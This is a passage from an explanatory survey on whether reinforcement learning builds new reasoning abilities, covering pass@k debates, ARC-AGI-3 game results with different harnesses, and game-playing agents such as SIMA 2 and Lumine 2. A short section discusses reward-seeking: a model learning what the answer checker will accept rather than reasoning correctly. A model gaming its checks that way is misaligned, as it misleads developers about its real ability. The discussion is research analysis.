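The models also solved some puzzles that were longer than those they were trained on. The smallest model found at least one correct answer in 32 attempts for 68 per cent of five-number puzzles and 41 per cent of six-number ones.

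The difficulty of a four-number puzzle depends on the shape of its solution. One way to make 24 from 8, 8, 3 and 3 is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). The model has to write "8 ÷" before the harder part in brackets, which must equal one third. Park and colleagues call such expressions right-heavy. The table shows how often the models were correct when they used each shape of expression with division as the main operation.

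| Shape | Example | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | (A + B) ÷ (C − D) | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Left-heavy | (A × B + C) ÷ D | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Right-heavy | A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) | 61% | 76% | 80% |

The paper's results suggest that larger models have less trouble planning ahead, although it calls the need to do so a fundamental barrier. The difference between left-heavy and right-heavy expressions fell from 16 points to 3, and with subtraction the largest model did slightly better on the right-heavy ones. In a controlled comparison, supervised fine-tuning produced a different order of difficulty, so the puzzles alone don't explain the weakness.

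Most of the models in these experiments have between 1 and 11 billion parameters, so their exact scores are weak evidence about the frontier models that play interactive games in the next section.

### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new combinations of skills or only makes a model choose more often the ones it could already produce. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of solving a problem is

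pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If reinforcement learning raises a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 1 to 90 per cent, the trained model leads the original by 89 percentage points. With 512 attempts, the original model also has a 99 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once, so the lead almost disappears. According to Sun and colleagues' summary, Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models equalled or beat them with many. The sceptics conclude that a model's reasoning stays within what it could already do before reinforcement learning.

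Yuan and colleagues reply that such tests include too many problems the original model can already solve. At depths one and two of their string task, the trained model's lead did shrink with more attempts. At depth five, it grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. They take this growth as evidence of a new skill.

A lead that grows with more attempts is weaker evidence than it appears, because it can also occur when both models have a small chance of success. If training raises the chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 0.001 to 0.005, the lead is 0.4 percentage points with one attempt and 45 points with 200, and it would shrink again with thousands. The result shows that the original model almost never solved these problems, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't solve them.

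Sun and colleagues set a stricter condition, using puzzles that the original model failed in all 128 attempts. In these puzzles, based on the game *Manufactoria*, the model must write a program in a small, unfamiliar language to sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Rewarding only complete solutions taught the model nothing. They then rewarded it for the share of test cases that each program passed, before returning to rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved fewer than 1 per cent of the puzzles for about 450 more training steps, after which its success rate rose suddenly to almost 100 per cent.

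This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce solutions that nobody would realistically get by sampling from the original model. But the training needed partial credit to get started, and even with partial credit it failed on a harder family of puzzles. Practice on other puzzles could replace partial credit only if they were similar enough to the target puzzles. Practice at matching colour patterns prepared the model for the target puzzles, but practice on equally difficult puzzles about reading colours as numbers didn't.

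Cheng and colleagues found that, on the same task, whether the lead from reinforcement learning lasted as attempts increased depended on the earlier fine-tuning. The lead remained at 512 attempts when the model had been fine-tuned on separate skills, but disappeared by 32 attempts when it had been fine-tuned on combined questions.

It is hard to know what an ordinary language model already learned in pretraining. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own transformer on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers, the model solved held-out problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even when given many more attempts. With rejection fine-tuning instead, the model improved quickly at first but then levelled off.

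Part of the dispute is about what "could already produce" means. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write every correct answer. The sceptics are also right that each update can strengthen only what the model already does at least occasionally, as Kong and colleagues' formula implies. But many such updates can add up to something the original model would almost never have done. Yuan and colleagues' model improved on chains of five functions although it had never been rewarded for a chain that long. When deciding how to train a model, it is more useful to know how many attempts the original would need than whether the skill counts as new.

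### Variety can also favour reward-seeking

Varied training helped models read new instructions and combine functions they hadn't practised together. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with computation held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward itself.

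A plausible reason for the prediction is that a model trained on more kinds of task with the same computation practises each kind less, so a trick that works on only one kind earns less reward overall. Careful reasoning can earn reward on every kind, but so can working out what the checking program will accept. Held-out tasks don't distinguish these two strategies if a similar program checks the answers. An experimenter would need tasks where the program accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one, just as the CoinRun experimenters had to move the coin.

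## Unfamiliar games with no instructions: ARC-AGI-3

In most of the experiments in the previous section, the prompt stated the task and often the rule too. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games released in March 2026, gives the player neither, so the player has to act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the design. The foundation, co-founded by Mike Knoop and François Chollet, bases its tests on Chollet's proposal to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

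### How the games work

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The grid changes only when the player acts, so quick reactions don't matter.

The first level of each game is easy enough that random play occasionally solves it. Later levels require the player to combine ideas from earlier ones, so each game tests whether the player can both discover new primitives and combine them.

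The designers tried to keep the games free of anything a player might know from elsewhere. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar objects such as keys, and green doesn't mean "go". Players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and characters that pursue goals. To check for novelty, the designers asked whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solution programs combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

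Of the 135 games, 25 are public. Another 55 are "semi-private" and are used for the official tests of commercial models, and the last 55 are for a competition between open-source programs. The private games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them. This makes the test stricter than the usual ones in Procgen and XLand, where the same generator builds the training and test tasks.

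### A bucket of paint

The games have code names, because ordinary titles might give clues. In the public game cd82, the player has a bucket of paint, and the top left of the screen shows a pattern. A successful player has to work out four things:

1. One key turns the bucket.
2. Another key dips it, which applies paint.
3. The direction of the bucket determines which side gets the paint.
4. The pattern in the top left is the target to copy.

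The solution is then to turn the bucket the right way, dip it, and repeat until the painting matches the target.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from two models, both of which scored below 1 per cent. In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth action that the first key turned the bucket, and by its sixth it had observed the second key applying paint. It never connected these effects to the target, and it scored zero. GPT-5.5 misidentified the game as a sand simulation or as Flood-It, an existing puzzle about filling areas with colour.

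A model can also win a level while working from a wrong assumption about the rules. In another public game, ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions on the assumption that a click teleported its character. The game was actually about matching shapes and pushing, and the second level couldn't be solved without doing both. Opus kept clicking on the targets and made no further progress.

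### Counting actions

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level,

S = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline, roughly the median number among people who completed the level. A model that needs 100 actions where people need 10 therefore gets only 1 per cent. A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline.

Each level is weighted by its number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, and level 3 three times as much. In a game with six levels, a model that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 21, or 29 per cent. To save money, the organisers stop a model once it has taken five times the human number of actions on a level.

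The human baseline comes from 486 members of the public who played at a test centre in San Francisco. Unlike the volunteers in the Atari study, they had not played the games before. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept only the games that at least two of them finished. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the human score as 100 per cent, but this means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person solved them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

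### An agent that learned what to click

In the summer of 2025, about eight months before the full release, ARC Prize held a 30-day competition with three public games and three hidden ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that the winner, StochasticGoose from Tufa Labs, scored 12.58 per cent on the hidden games.

StochasticGoose was a four-layer convolutional network that learned while it played. It used a simple form of reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture, then explored mainly with those. In the public game vc33, it clicked almost 350 times without any effect before it learned which objects responded. It had no representation of the goal, so it could finish a level only by chance, though it was more likely to do so than an agent clicking at random. Because its weights changed during the test, its result is neither zero-shot generalisation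 nor in-context adaptation.

The agent finished 18 levels but used 255,964 actions. An entry that included a language model finished only five levels but used 11,890 actions and scored 8.04 per cent. ARC Prize concluded that random search could solve some of the preview games too easily. For the full benchmark, the designers aimed for levels that random play would solve less than once in 10,000 attempts.

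The best language models did very poorly at first. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4 per cent and GPT-5.4 0.2 per cent. These scores can't be compared directly with StochasticGoose's, because the games and the scoring had changed.

### A hand-built harness

A harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using only three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games. In a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per cent with a Duke University harness that let it write Python code to search its own history. In BP35, it scored 0 per cent with and without the harness.

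The first result shows that Opus could read the grid and send actions correctly, so the test's format wasn't what had held it back. The organisers also conclude that success with such a harness on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. The example supports this less well, because neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games the researchers had worked with. The example does show that the harness helped far more on one of these games than on the other.

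### From 8 to 100 per cent in four months

GPT-5.6 Sol had the best official score in early July 2026, at 7.8 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent later that month, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, scored much higher with a "provider adapter" than with ARC Prize's standard harness. The adapter uses the memory features that OpenAI built for its own models.

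The table gives the best scores on the semi-private games. The later models' adapter scores come from the leaderboard in ARC Prize's *Results*, and their standard scores from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
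| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The benchmark no longer separates the leading models when they use the adapters. The models rank differently with the standard harness, and Fable 5.2 is well ahead.

Smaller models are still far behind. Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in which the model infers a rule from worked examples, but 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Inferring rules from given examples is evidently not enough for ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to produce the evidence itself.

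Open-source programs have also improved. In June, the leading competition entry again came from Tufa Labs. ARC Prize (2026) describes it as an open language model, Qwen 3.6 with 27 billion parameters, that plays by writing and running Python code. The team found that the model did worse with hand-made tools than when it could improvise. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs had reached 72.56 per cent by the end of the competition with a program that can run offline.

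### What the harness lets a model remember

OpenAI traced GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance to two causes in the official harness. The model reasons privately before each action, and the harness deleted this reasoning afterwards. The model still had its past moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work the game out again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is room for at most about 40 screens of 4,096 cells each.

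OpenAI then kept the private reasoning and replaced the deletion of old messages with compaction, which summarises the history when it gets too long. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. (This score is not comparable with Opus 5's 30.2 per cent, which is for the harder semi-private games.)

A more elaborate harness raised the same model's score much further without changing its weights. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games. If a game's score was below 80, they reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which inflates the figure somewhat. The public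 games are also a weak test of a harness, because anyone can study them while building one.

For GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize repeated the comparison at six settings of reasoning effort. Five of them are shown here.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

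More reasoning usually helps Astra with the standard harness, where it can keep only the notes it chooses to write, but makes almost no difference with the adapter. This fits OpenAI's explanation that a model without its earlier thoughts has to spend effort reconstructing them.

The bottom row fits this explanation less well, because the adapter still raised the score by 61 points with reasoning switched off, when there should be little private reasoning to preserve. Much of that gain probably comes from compaction or some other difference in how much of the history the model can see.

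The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for declaring a new era of AI based on the higher score of 99.9 per cent. But the adapter contains general memory features and no strategy for ARC-AGI-3, unlike a harness built around particular games. According to The Decoder, Chollet considers such settings fair if they are available to every user and weren't developed for the benchmark.

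The adapter score gives the fairer comparison with people, because human testers had no notepad but could remember their thoughts between moves. The standard harness also tests how well a model decides what to write down when it will remember nothing else. Astra is much worse at this than at learning a game. Its weights stay fixed during play in both setups, as AdA's did, so it has to store whatever it learns about a game in its context.

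### Astra's notes

Astra's notes help explain how it can play from a written record. It developed a shorthand for each game that described objects, rules and plans in very few characters. In s5i5, a game with coloured parts that grow, shrink and rotate, one note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". This is a three-step plan in which 8 and 10 stand for colours. Another note, "rotate=(49,18)", records which cell to click to rotate a part. In wa30, where the player carries things, Astra noted the turn, its position, that it was carrying nothing, and that it faced west.

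Astra's notes record the effect of each control in a form Astra can use in a sequence of moves. Opus 4.7 lacked this when it played cd82. It had observed what two keys did but had no plan that used them.

A harness called PRO-LONG also let Astra run code, and Astra used it to turn such rules into programs. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes. It later added programs to handle combat, predict the patrols, and compare Astra's predictions with the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these runs as results for the model and its tools together.

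### More efficient than people?

With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to remain a clear difference between people and AI even after AI could finish the games.

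The comparison somewhat understates how well Astra does against people, because the human baseline for each level excludes everyone who failed to complete it. But it also counts only actions in the game, so a model can reason, run code and consider thousands of moves before making one, with no penalty. People still cost far less. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

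### How much of this is due to reinforcement learning?

OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained Astra, so we can't tell from the scores what reinforcement learning contributed. Astra may also differ from earlier models in its size, pretraining data and training tasks. Some of the improvement over the scores at launch required no training, because changing the harness alone raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 95.35 per cent.

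The organisers worry most that a developer could generate many games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them. They believe something like this happened with the earlier ARC tests, intentionally or not. During a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colours that the numbers in its puzzles stand for. The model still used the correct colours in its reasoning, so ARC puzzles were probably common in its training data.

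Keeping the test games private doesn't remove this worry. A model trained on thousands of similar games would still have to generalise to the private ones, as AdA did to its held-out tasks, but it would already have learned to try clicking on things and that an isolated pattern in a corner is often the target. Its score would then be weaker evidence of how it handles a kind of task it has never practised. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI trained Astra this way.

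To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers would have to test the same model before and after that training, with the same harness and a known set of practice games. Ning and colleagues did this with a small Qwen model, but nobody has published such a comparison for a model as strong as Astra.

ARC Prize also points out that its games have a narrow format. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every level has a definite end. The organisers therefore don't take Astra's result as proof of general intelligence. They are working on a successor, planned for early 2027, that will test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

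### Commercial games

Commercial video games are richer than ARC-AGI-3 in most respects. They run in real time, show detailed 3D scenes and take many hours to finish. But they are more familiar, because they share conventions with other games and people have written a lot about them.

Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) introduced an agent that plays a range of 3D games and talks with its user. The first SIMA could carry out more than 600 skills on instruction, such as "climb the ladder", using the image on the screen and a virtual keyboard and mouse. SIMA 2 was built around a Gemini language model so that it could also reason about longer-term goals. It first learned from recordings of people playing, and could then practise in a new game by trial and error, with Gemini setting tasks and judging the attempts. It generalised well to games outside its training set and came much closer to human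 performance than the first version.

Another agent, *Lumine* (2025), learned from gameplay in *Genshin Impact* and was then fine-tuned on examples of reasoning. Without further training, it completed a 100-minute mission in *Wuthering Waves* and the first chapter of *Honkai: Star Rail*, which takes about five hours.

Its successor has a broader training set. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) reports training on more than 10,000 hours of gameplay from 134 games. The agent starts from a pretrained model with 9 billion parameters, according to *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). It finished the main story of *Cyberpunk 2077* in 23.7 hours, slightly less than the 27.3 hours an average player takes.

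Lumine 2 trained on *Cyberpunk 2077* but not on its expansion, *Phantom Liberty*, so completing the expansion's main story is better evidence of generalisation than its performance in the base game. The expansion keeps the same controls and style of combat, which makes it closer to new levels of the same game than to a new game. In entirely new games, such as *Phantom Blade Zero*, Lumine 2 made hours of progress, a weaker result than finishing them.

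Both Lumine agents learned mostly from gameplay data, so their success is evidence for large, varied training sets rather than for reinforcement learning in particular. Zou found that low-level control is no longer the main problem. Lumine 2 can refer to the last 24 seconds in detail and to several minutes of earlier events, and its recurring failures come from limited memory and difficulty learning new things during play. The harness changes in ARC-AGI-3 also suggest that memory and learning during play are the bottleneck.

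### Repeated play and small variations

A score on ARC-AGI-3 measures a player's first run through a game, but not whether the player would do better the next time. EBR-bench, which the research organisation Epoch AI introduced in July 2026, tests learning across repeated play. In *Learn2Play Bench*, the best students were more likely than AI agents to follow a bad attempt with a new personal best, so people may keep an advantage in learning from repeated play.

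A model with a high score can also fail occasionally on easy tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. They based the questions on ones that at least one model had answered wrongly. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when a question counted as correct only if the model answered it and its close variants correctly on every try.

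Random errors alone could produce a fall of this size, without any special weakness with variants. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, and errs at random, would get five tries in a row right 86 per cent of the time. But the actual errors were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73 per cent of them, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text. ARC-AGI-3 largely avoids this weakness because language models receive the grid as text rather than as a picture.
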